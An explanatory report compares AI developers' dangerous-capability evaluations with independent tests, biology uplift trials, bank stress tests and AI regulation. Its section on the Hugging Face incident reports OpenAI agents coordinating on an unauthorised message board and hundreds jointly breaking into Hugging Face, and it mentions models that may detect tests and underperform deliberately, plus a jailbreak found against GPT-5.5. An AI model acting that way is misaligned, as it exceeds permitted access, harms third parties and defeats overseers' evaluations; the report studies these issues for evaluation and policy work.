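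A developer's score on a named public benchmark is probably accurate for the test conditions the developer used. A developer's claim that its model matches rival models deserves more doubt, because the developer chose the benchmarks.

### What firms did after adverse findings

Developers sometimes respond quickly to independent testing. In six hours, AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards. AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem, so it is not publicly known whether the updates fixed the problem AISI found.

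OpenAI's gpt-oss model card lists which outside recommendations the company adopted and which it did not. OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to 8. Readers can spot such differences when a developer publishes a list like this, but few developers do.

OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during tests by AISI and Irregular, and stressed that the conditions "did not reflect ordinary deployment". That is a fair point about the risk from ordinary customers, but it is irrelevant to the models' ability.

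Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined companies' public responses to independent findings more systematically. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under developers' own policies. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of those (86%) the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

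The study counts a company as having responded only if it publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded, so 86% is an upper limit on the share of findings that companies ignored. Outsiders can't see quiet fixes, so they can't tell how far below 86% the true share is. The findings also include far more than disputed capability scores, and the right response to a disputed score may be a corrected estimate instead of a new safeguard.

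Governments did not make up for the lack of company responses. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

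## Checks against human trials and real incidents

When a developer and an outside body disagree about a model, the gap between their estimates doesn't show which one is right. Agreement also proves less than it seems to, because both may have made the same mistake. Let T be the true level of danger, A the developer's estimate and B the outsider's. Each estimate contains an error that both evaluators share (s) and one of its own (a or b):

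A = T + s + a

B = T + s + b

A − B = a − b

The shared error cancels out when A and B are compared, so it can be large even when they are identical. For example, two evaluators who both use written questions to judge whether a novice could do dangerous laboratory work may agree closely and both be wrong. Finding the shared error requires measuring something closer to the harm itself. Researchers have done this in biology through trials with human participants, and an accident at OpenAI provided a check for hacking.

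### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The eight-week trial ran in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

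Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks that model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the low rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

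The intermediate results favour AI slightly. On cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance. Still, its upper limit makes a fivefold effect look very unlikely for these models and users.

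### The same generation of models on written questions

Question-based tests had suggested a much larger effect. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also matched or beat experts on several of their developers' biology tests. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the three laboratory tasks. Some lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result.

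The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a larger, fivefold effect in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They therefore did not expect risk to rise in proportion to success in the laboratory.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) discusses the laboratory trial alongside another published the same month, in which novices answered questions from eight biology benchmarks. Those who could use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were about four times as accurate as those without AI. The two trials used similar people and overlapping models, so the type of task probably explains much of the difference between this fourfold gain and the laboratory trial's gain of about 1.4 times. In another study, which CSIS attributes to the UK's AISI,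 non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, but they did not have to carry it out.

One explanation from Hong and colleagues is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. The other explanation is that participants may have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

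If the result is explained by participants using the model poorly, the trial understates what a more skilled user could achieve. METR warns against relying on such trials alone for this reason. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, so it is hard to translate the completion rates into a level of risk.

The result mildly supports OpenAI's conclusion that o3 was below its High threshold in biology, although OpenAI's published scores did not justify that conclusion. The result can't confirm the conclusion, because participants used o3 alongside other firms' models and later GPT-5, and the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also provides little evidence about thresholds for expert teams, such as Anthropic's CB-2. METR expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder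 to recruit and success in novel research is harder to define.

Developers can't wait for a trial like this before every release. Four people worked on it for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The models it tested are now more than a year old. METR proposes running trials about every six months to check the faster tests that developers use in between.

### Developers' own trials with people

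Developers have mostly tested whether AI helps people write plans. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published in January 2024, found no significant effect. Anthropic's later reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview describe larger effects for experts. Meta's unpublished tests of Llama 4 included a trial with novices.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Control group | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
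| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Internet without AI | Share completing three tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (history) | 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students | Written plans for a biological threat | Internet only | Accuracy on a 10-point scale | Experts gained 0.88 points, students 0.25 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 report | PhD-level experts | Virus reconstruction | Internet only | Performance on the task | 1.97 times the control group's |
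| Anthropic, Mythos Preview report | 33 PhD-level biologists | Protocols for virology and a catastrophic scenario | Internet only | Share of the maximum score | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |
| UK AISI | Non-experts | Written viral-recovery protocol | Internet only | Whether the protocol was feasible | 4.7 times the odds |

The multiples are not comparable, partly because they measure different quantities. AISI's figure is a ratio of odds. If 10% of the control group succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 34%, or 3.4 times as high. If half the control group succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean a success rate of 82%, or 1.6 times as high.

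The highest possible ratio of the AI group's score to the control group's also differs between trials. Anthropic's control group scored 0.37, so perfect plans from the AI group would have scored 2.7 times as much. In the laboratory trial, where 6.6% of the control group finished, the ratio could have reached about 15.

A higher score also doesn't mean a proportionally higher chance of success. Suppose a project has ten independent steps that must all work, and AI raises the chance of completing each from 70% to 80%. The average score rises by a factor of only 1.14, but the chance of finishing the project rises from 2.8% to 10.7%, a factor of 3.8. The score can also rise more than the chance of success if AI helps with most steps but not with the one where people usually fail. Hong and colleagues saw better progress through the steps without a higher completion rate, and the best plans in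 Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial were still not fully viable.

Even two results from the same developer can be hard to compare. The scores in the Mythos Preview report give a ratio of 1.7, lower than the 1.97 in the earlier Opus 4.5 report. The two reports used different tasks, which is a more likely explanation for the drop than AI having become less helpful to experts. To compare two firms' models, an evaluator would have to test both with similar people, using the same task, control group and scoring method.

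### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been working on ExploitGym tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

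OpenAI published its report on the GPT-5.6 family on July 9, a day after the agents first reached the internet and two days before they broke into Hugging Face. It wrote that Sol had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an outside evaluation, similarly describes "clear limitations against hardened targets" and reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges on real software and hardware. But in August, OpenAI concluded from the incident that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments".

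The incident doesn't refute the earlier estimates of Sol, because the internal model carried out most of the attack. One Sol agent repeated a break-in that other agents had already worked out, then tried but failed to get wider access. But the estimates gave outsiders an incomplete picture of what OpenAI's models could do, because OpenAI's report covered models it was about to release, while a more capable one was already running inside the company.

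#### Whether earlier tests had registered the ability

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability was not surprising. Sol and Anthropic's Mythos models had already found unknown flaws in real software and taken over simulated company networks. Both also scored well above the previous trend on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. One of the people who investigated the incident disagreed and wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her.

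Epoch AI's argument is persuasive for the individual skills, though it came the day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, when the relevant tests were easier to pick out. The argument is weaker for the attack as a whole, because its evidence came from other models and from Sol, which played a small part in the attack, and because it appeared a month before the investigators described how hundreds of agents had cooperated. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run.

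A simple example shows how much sharing can matter. Suppose an attack requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of making any one of them. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one makes all three is

1 − (1 − 0.005³)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.009%

If they share every discovery, each one has to be made only once by anyone in the group, and the chance becomes

(1 − (1 − 0.005)⁷⁰⁰)³ ≈ 91%

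The example assumes that the agents' chances are independent and that the agents share perfectly, which real agents don't. But it explains how a developer and an outside evaluator could both measure single agents accurately and still underestimate a group. Running more separate attempts would not correct the error.

Capability tests also don't measure whether a model will use its abilities without permission. METR's tests of Sol before its release concentrated on capability rather than alignment. OpenAI later found that its production instructions and harness could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Those settings change how often models attempt an attack, so a low attack rate under them would be poor evidence that the models lack the skill.

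#### A flaw in the benchmark

The investigation also changed what an ExploitGym score means. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. If those tasks are impossible, the highest legitimate score is about 78%. The 42.4% that OpenAI later reported for GPT-6 Astra would then be 54% of the achievable maximum, if the model was tested on the same tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, which would lower the limit further. A developer and an outsider could agree on a model's score and both mistake its failures on impossible tasks for a lack of skill.

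### Why neither kind of evidence ranks developers

A randomised trial can show whether access to AI changed what a particular group of people achieved. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely between three firms' models, so their result doesn't show how much each firm's models contributed. Giving each firm's models to a separate group would solve this, and METR notes that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. But researchers would need about 680 people in each group, or roughly 2,000 for three firms, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% completion rate from a 15% one.

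An incident can prove that models are able to do something under the conditions in which it happened. Whether the public hears of an incident depends on much more than ability:

chance of a known incident = chance of an opportunity × chance the model tries × chance it succeeds × chance that someone detects and discloses it

Each chance assumes that the earlier events have happened, and only the third directly measures ability. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, many with impossible tasks and some with enough budget to run for days. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI linked it to its agents. Another developer with an equally capable model might have no known incident because it ran fewer agents, isolated them better or failed to notice an attack.

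Investigators would need to rerun the models to estimate their ability from an incident. METR considers such reruns necessary for a thorough investigation, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal model, and they relied heavily on Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse the records. Even a successful rerun would cover only OpenAI's models unless investigators put other firms' models in the same situation.

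## Evidence from bank stress tests

Banks, like AI developers, estimate their own risks and report them to outsiders. They have done so long enough that researchers can compare the estimates with one another and sometimes with actual losses. The stress test is the exercise most like a dangerous-capability evaluation. It projects how a bank would fare in a hypothetical crisis, such as a deep recession with high unemployment and falling asset prices. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a 2025 case study for Microsoft, Kathryn Judge ranks stress testing among the most important changes in regulation since the 2008 crisis.

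The main result of a stress test is a capital ratio. A bank's capital is its equity, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The ratio is this capital divided by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

### A European test, step by step

*Modeling Your Stress Away* (2018), by US Federal Reserve economists Niepmann and Stebunovs, describes how the European Banking Authority (EBA) ran its 2014 and 2016 stress tests. Each test covered banks' loans and other assets as of December 31. Supervisors published a baseline and an adverse scenario several months later, so a bank couldn't improve its result by selling its riskiest loans after seeing the scenarios.

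Each bank then ran both scenarios through its own models and projected its capital ratio over three years. In simplified form, the calculation is

capital ratio = (starting capital + income − losses) / risk-weighted assets

A bank with €12 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets starts with a capital ratio of 12%. If it has €200 billion of loans and its models project losses of 1%, 1.5% and 1% in the three years, it loses €7 billion. With €3 billion of income over the same period, it ends with €8 billion of capital and a ratio of 8%. A model that projected losses one-fifth lower would give the same bank a final ratio of 9.4%.

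The EBA requires banks to assume that their balance sheets stay static, so they can't improve their results by assuming they would stop lending or sell bad loans during the recession. It also prescribes some of the modelling. In 2018, according to Open Risk Manual's *EBA 2018 Credit Risk Stress Test*, a bank had to treat a loan's credit risk as significantly higher if the borrower's lifetime probability of default tripled, regardless of its own accounting rules.

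Supervisors compared the banks' projections with those from their own "challenger" model, questioned the banks, and sometimes adjusted the figures. The EBA then published each bank's results, including loss rates by country, type of loan, scenario and year. In 2014, banks that fell below a set ratio had to raise capital. The 2016 test had no pass mark, but supervisors used the results when they set each bank's capital requirement.

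### The American test

In the United States, banks supply the data and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) runs its own models, which use the same parameters for every bank. Two banks with identical loans should therefore get the same projected loan losses. American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing and the Significance of Opening Scenarios* explains that the Fed uses the largest fall in a bank's capital ratio to set an additional capital requirement. Banks also run their own stress tests, which Judge considers useful mainly for showing how well banks manage risk.

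| | European test | US test |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scenario | Supervisors | The Fed |
| Whose models project the losses | Each bank's, within a common method | The Fed's, with the same parameters for all banks |
| Second opinion | Supervisors' challenger model | Banks' own stress tests |
| Effect on capital requirements | One input among several (since 2016) | Direct |

The US test is closer to fixed-protocol testing by an outside body, and the European test is closer to a benchmark that developers run themselves under agreed rules. The US results are easier to compare because banks can't choose a more lenient model. But a common model isn't necessarily neutral. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite work by Bird and colleagues (2015), who found that the Fed's published projections seemed too favourable to large banks and too harsh on poorly capitalised ones.

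Banks' own projections also differ persistently from the Fed's, and outsiders can predict only part of the difference, according to research by Covas (2017) that the two economists cite. Banks and the Fed disagree even though they share a legal definition of capital and have years of practice. A gap between an AI developer's estimate and an outside evaluator's is therefore not, on its own, evidence of bad faith.

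### Different estimates for the same loan

Large loans often have several lenders, and each separately estimates the probability that the borrower will default. This probability depends on the borrower, not on the lender, so the estimates should agree.

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used confidential data on 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013 to compare risk estimates from 15 large banks. They compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates were 25% below the median on average, and another's were 69% above it.

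Differences like these affect how safe a bank appears, because banks use the estimates to calculate their risk-weighted assets. For a typical loan in the study, lowering the default probability from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the share of the loan that counts as risk-weighted assets from 90% to 75%. If two banks each had $9 billion of capital and the same $100 billion of such loans, the bank with the higher estimate would report a capital ratio of 10% and the other would report 12%.

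Banks with less capital tended to report lower default probabilities. They had the most to gain from doing so, but they may also just have been more optimistic. Plosser and Santos give several reasons to doubt that optimism explains the whole pattern:

- It persisted when they looked at changes within each bank over time, which removes the effect of a bank's permanent attitude to risk.
- It was stronger for the loans that took up most of a bank's portfolio, where a low estimate saves more capital.
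- It was weaker for publicly listed borrowers, about whom banks have less room for judgement.
- The estimates from banks with little capital also did a poorer job of explaining the interest rates those banks charged. This suggests that the banks knew things about their borrowers that they left out of their reported estimates.

The comparison shows which banks report less risk than others, but not whose estimates are accurate. For evidence on accuracy, Plosser and Santos cite a study of German banks by Behn and colleagues that also used data on defaults. The banks reported lower default probabilities for loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' own models than for loans under standard rules, but the loans with the lower estimates defaulted more often.

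Incentives explain only part of the disagreement between banks. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, studied nine large US banks and also found wide differences, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link part of the disagreement to differences between banks' credit models.

Errors with no consistent direction do less harm in banking than they would in AI, because a bank has so many loans that overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. A developer assigns only a few danger levels a year, so such errors could easily put two firms' models in the wrong order.

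#### Hypothetical portfolios

Regulators can also make such a comparison by giving every bank the same list of imaginary loans to assess. Because the borrowers are identical, any difference in the estimates must come from the banks' methods or judgement. Plosser and Santos report that when the UK's Financial Services Authority compared banks' estimates for a hypothetical common portfolio in 2012, the banks differed on both the probability of default and how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted.

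In an equivalent exercise for AI, several developers would test the same open-weight model, and each would assign it a danger level under its own policy. If one firm rated the model High in cyber and another ruled out the corresponding level in its own policy, the difference would have to come from the firms' tests, definitions or judgement. No developer would have to share an unreleased model. Government institutes have already tested the same models together, but they compared their own test settings, not developers' verdicts.

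### How banks' models changed between tests

Because the EBA publishes such detailed results, Niepmann and Stebunovs could estimate how each bank's model turned a recession into losses. They assumed that a bank's loss rate l follows

log(l / (1 − l)) = α + β × F

where F summarises the state of a country's economy, α sets the bank's general level of losses, and β measures how strongly its losses respond when the economy gets worse. Consider two banks that both start with a loss rate of 1%. If F rises by one unit, a bank with a β of 1 projects losses of 2.7%, and a bank with a β of 0.5 projects 1.6%. In the 2016 test, β averaged about 1 across banks with a standard deviation of 0.53, so banks' models responded very differently to the same recession.

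The economists estimated the models of 50 banks separately for 2014 and 2016. They then split the change in each bank's projected losses into two parts:

effect of new loans and scenarios = losses(2014 model, 2016 conditions) − losses(2014 model, 2014 conditions)

effect of the new model = losses(2016 model, 2016 conditions) − losses(2014 model, 2016 conditions)

The banks whose losses would have risen most under their old models made the changes that reduced losses most. If all 50 banks had kept their 2014 models, their losses in the 2016 adverse scenario would have been higher by an average of 2.8% of their capital. For the 20 banks that benefited most, the figure was 12%. If both figures are simple averages, the changes must have raised losses at the other 30 banks, by about 3% of capital on average:

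(50 × 2.8 − 20 × 12) / 30 ≈ −3.3

VoxEU's *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, a summary by the same economists, describes some banks as manipulating the results. That is a strong word for this evidence, because some negative correlation between the two effects would appear even if no bank had acted strategically. The losses under the 2014 model and 2016 conditions appear in both equations with opposite signs, so an error in estimating them makes one effect look larger and the other smaller.

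The market's reaction is better evidence that the new models didn't reflect safer loans. When the EBA published the 2016 results, share prices and the cost of insuring against default both rose more at banks whose model changes had reduced projected losses more. Investors seem to have expected lower capital requirements and higher dividends rather than less risk. Niepmann and Stebunovs also found the pattern after controlling for changes in how risky the banks' loans were.

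However, the banks' models did not get worse at predicting losses overall, and may have improved slightly. Banks that had underestimated losses in 2014 tended to raise their projections, while banks with more realistic models had more room to lower theirs. Philippon and colleagues, whose method the economists adapted, had found the 2011 and 2014 tests informative and unbiased. The percentages above come from an early version of the paper, and Niepmann and Stebunovs published a journal version in 2024.

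AI developers could use the same calculation whenever they change a test, with only one extra set of runs to score the new model on the old version. If an old model scored 40% on the old version, and a new model scores 55% on the old version but 42% on the new one, the model has improved by 15 points and the change in the test has hidden 13 of them.

### Tests that firms know in advance

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large American mortgage companies, did well in mandatory stress tests from 2002 until the companies failed in 2008. *Written Testimony of Greg Feldberg* (Feldberg, 2024), given to a US House subcommittee, explains why the tests missed the growing danger. Feldberg was a Fed analyst during the crisis and now directs research at Yale's financial stability programme.

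The law fixed the central scenario and required the companies' regulator to publish the entire model. The regulator never updated its estimates, even though mortgage lending had changed in well-documented ways. Feldberg cites three economists in the Federal Reserve system who thought this requirement was partly to blame, because it made any change administratively cumbersome.

Feldberg distinguishes between disclosing a test's inputs, such as the regulator's models, and its outputs, meaning each bank's results. Publishing more inputs helps banks understand their results but also helps them optimise for the test. By his count, the US, the euro area and the UK publish their model specifications, while Japan, Australia and Switzerland don't. Of the seven jurisdictions he compares, only the US publishes specific loss rates for each type of asset in advance.

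Banks and business groups sued the Fed in December 2024 over its secret models and its failure to seek public comment on scenarios (Reason, 2024). The Fed later proposed opening its scenarios to comment. American Action Forum expects this to bring in useful outside knowledge, but warns that predictable scenarios make it easier for banks to tailor their portfolios to the test.

Advance knowledge of the test is a bigger problem for AI evaluations than for bank stress tests. A bank that sells risky property loans to do well in a simulated property crash has at least reduced its exposure to a real one. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them without removing the underlying ability. AI evaluators therefore have a stronger case than bank regulators for keeping test details private.

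#### Risks outside the scenario

Even a secret stress test can miss the risk that matters. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after interest rates rose, but in the Fed's standard scenario, rates fall in a recession. According to Informa Connect, the 2026 test of 32 large banks still used falling rates.

A scenario with rising rates might not have revealed the problem either. Feldberg cites an analysis by Covas, who works for a banking industry group, which found that higher rates would have increased Silicon Valley Bank's projected income and offset some of its losses. Feldberg accepts the point but argues that a different kind of test would have worked. An international standard, which US regulators never adopted, flags banks whose economic value falls too far when rates change. The bank's own filings showed that a two-percentage-point rise would have reduced this value by 22% in 2020 and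 35% in 2021, well above the standard's limit, which Feldberg reads as 15%.

Scores from a common test can therefore be comparable and still leave out the main danger. Tests of single AI agents had the same weakness before hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face. Feldberg wants the Fed to use several scenarios, and an AI evaluator could likewise vary the type of attack, the number of agents and the skill of the person using them.

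### Limits of the analogy

Bank supervisors report stress test results in common units. A capital ratio has a legal definition, and a projected loss of €7 billion means the same thing at every bank. AI developers have no common unit for danger. They define their capability levels in words, with different baselines, and a score on a hacking test doesn't convert into expected deaths or damage. A common unit would help, but it wouldn't be enough to make estimates comparable. Banks with identical loans can still report different capital ratios because the calculation uses each bank's own estimates of default risk.

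Bank supervisors also have the legal power to demand data from every large bank for the same date and to make a weak bank hold more capital. The shared exercises for AI developers have been voluntary.

When the US ran its first supervisory stress test in 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis, regulators needed financial support for the banks as well as power over them. Judge emphasises that Congress had already provided $700 billion, which the Treasury could use to support any bank that was too weak and couldn't raise money from investors. Regulators could risk publishing bad news because they had a remedy for it. A Federal Reserve (2025) speech on the history of the tests also says that the government's support played a big part in their success.

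The remedy for a dangerous AI model depends on how the developer released it. A developer can restrict access to a model on its own servers, but can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. An outside body that finds a serious danger in an open-weight model may therefore hesitate to publish the details. Testing such models before release avoids this problem.

#### Checking estimates against losses

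Ordinary loans default often enough for supervisors to check banks' estimates. If a bank reports a default probability p₀ and the true probability is p, the number of loans needed to detect the difference within a year is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − p₀)²

If a bank reports a default rate of 0.75% when the true rate is 1%, n is about 6,100 loans. A supervisor would need more in practice because defaults tend to cluster in recessions, but a large lender has far more loans than that.

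Catastrophes involving AI are too rare for this kind of check. If one developer's model had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's had a 1% chance, the chance of ten years without one would be 99% for the first model and 90% for the second. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence about which model was safer, and both would be obsolete long before then. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because smaller ones are common and it is often clear whether they worked.

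Stress tests are harder to check than ordinary loan estimates because the recession in the scenario usually doesn't happen. *Back-testing European stress tests* (2017) proposes a way to check the 2014 test. The paper estimates how banks' projected losses depended on the economy, as Niepmann and Stebunovs did, and then puts in the economic conditions that actually followed to get a prediction that can be compared with actual losses. It notes that nobody had systematically checked the validity of stress tests after the event before. Even with this method, results from a mild period can't show whether the models would be accurate in a severe crisis.

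AI evaluators could borrow the idea on a smaller scale. If a developer predicts from a written test that novices using its model would complete a laboratory task 20% of the time, a later trial can check the prediction under the conditions that actually applied. To make this possible, the developer has to state its assumptions about the users, their tools and the time they have.

#### The thing under test

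The people who build a bank's models can bias the result of a stress test, and supervisors have developed ways to catch them, such as challenger models and comparisons with other banks. AI evaluators have to consider bias from the developer too, but also that the model itself may recognise the test and underperform on purpose. Banking offers no precedent for this second problem, because a loan portfolio can't do either.

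A bank's loans also change slowly enough that a snapshot from December is still useful months later, whereas AI developers can replace a model within weeks. Fixing the model version before anyone sees the tasks is still good practice, because it prevents a developer from adjusting the model to the test, but the result goes out of date much sooner than a bank's.

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which introduces Judge's study and seven others, acknowledges that no analogy fits AI perfectly. It groups bank stress tests with cybersecurity as fields where regulators may use tests more to understand risks than to trigger enforcement. That roughly describes the European tests since 2016, but not the American ones, whose results directly change how much capital a bank must hold. Microsoft develops AI models itself and would be subject to any enforcement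 that tests triggered, so it has an interest in emphasizing insight over enforcement.

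## Rules on test methods, access and disclosure

The law lets bank supervisors give every bank the same scenario. Rules for AI developers mostly require each firm to test its own models and explain how, but let the firm choose the tests.

| Rules | Legal force | Test | Conditions | Publication | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act binding, Code optional | Developer's choice | At least state-of-the-art elicitation | Report to the regulator; public summary only where needed | Yes, with two exemptions; the Commission can also test |
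| California, SB 53 | Binding | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Summary of risk assessments and results | Not required, but the developer must disclose any |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from January 1, 2027 | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Similar to California's | Not required |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | Classified cyber benchmark | Not public | Not required | By the government, if the developer takes part |
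| White House accord | Voluntary | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Not required | By an auditor that each company hires |

### The EU's Act and Code

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models must evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but the Act doesn't name any. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds some detail. Signing it is optional, and developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

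According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. Signatories can do this by adapting the token budget, harness, tools, prompts or fine-tuning.

This amounts to best-effort testing with a minimum standard, which constrains developers somewhat. AISI's large-budget cyber runs cost so little that a developer could hardly argue that a real attacker would stop at 2 million tokens. But two signatories could both comply even if one allowed 50 million tokens and the other 500 million, or if one reported a single attempt and the other pass@5. The standard also rises as techniques improve, so a score from early 2026 may have met a lower standard than a score from December.

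The Code also calls for scientific rigour, for example by using large enough samples, repeating runs and keeping test questions out of the training data. These practices would make each firm's score more reliable but would not make test conditions the same across firms.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer is exempt if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts, or if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another. The comparison required for the second exemption is less reliable the more the two models' test conditions differ. A developer rarely knows enough about a competitor's model to make this comparison, so it will usually have to use one of its own.

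Under the Code, developers send full model reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary only if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office may therefore be able to compare developers' test conditions in more detail than outsiders can.

#### The Commission's own tests

Article 92 of the EU AI Act also lets the AI Office test models itself, either to check a developer's compliance when the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

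The European Commission has since set out the procedure in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that a draft of the rules covered model weights and the infrastructure hosting a model.

With these powers, the AI Office could run the same tasks in the same harness on every leading model sold in the EU, which would be the closest thing to a supervisory stress test for AI. But Article 92 permits evaluations without requiring them, and it is better suited to investigating a particular developer or risk than to testing all developers every year.

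### State laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds. With every new model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives readers some protection against invented scores but not against true scores published without the harness and budget.

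New York's legislature came closer to requiring repeatable tests when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for a third party to replicate them. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach of published frameworks and reports.

These laws overlap with the EU's Code, so developers can at least write one document for several regulators. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that draws mainly on the Code but also on SB 53. If several firms used such a template, readers could find the same information in the same place in each firm's document and more easily see what was missing.

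As introduced in 2025, another Californian bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. Every developer certified by the same body would have met the same standard, but with several competing bodies, developers would have had a reason to choose the most lenient one.

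### A classified test of hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, comes closest to prescribing a common test. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not allow these provisions to be used to create a mandatory licence.

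The test covers only hacking, so developers' estimates of biology and AI research capabilities would remain as hard to compare as before. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack, which fits the test's narrow focus.

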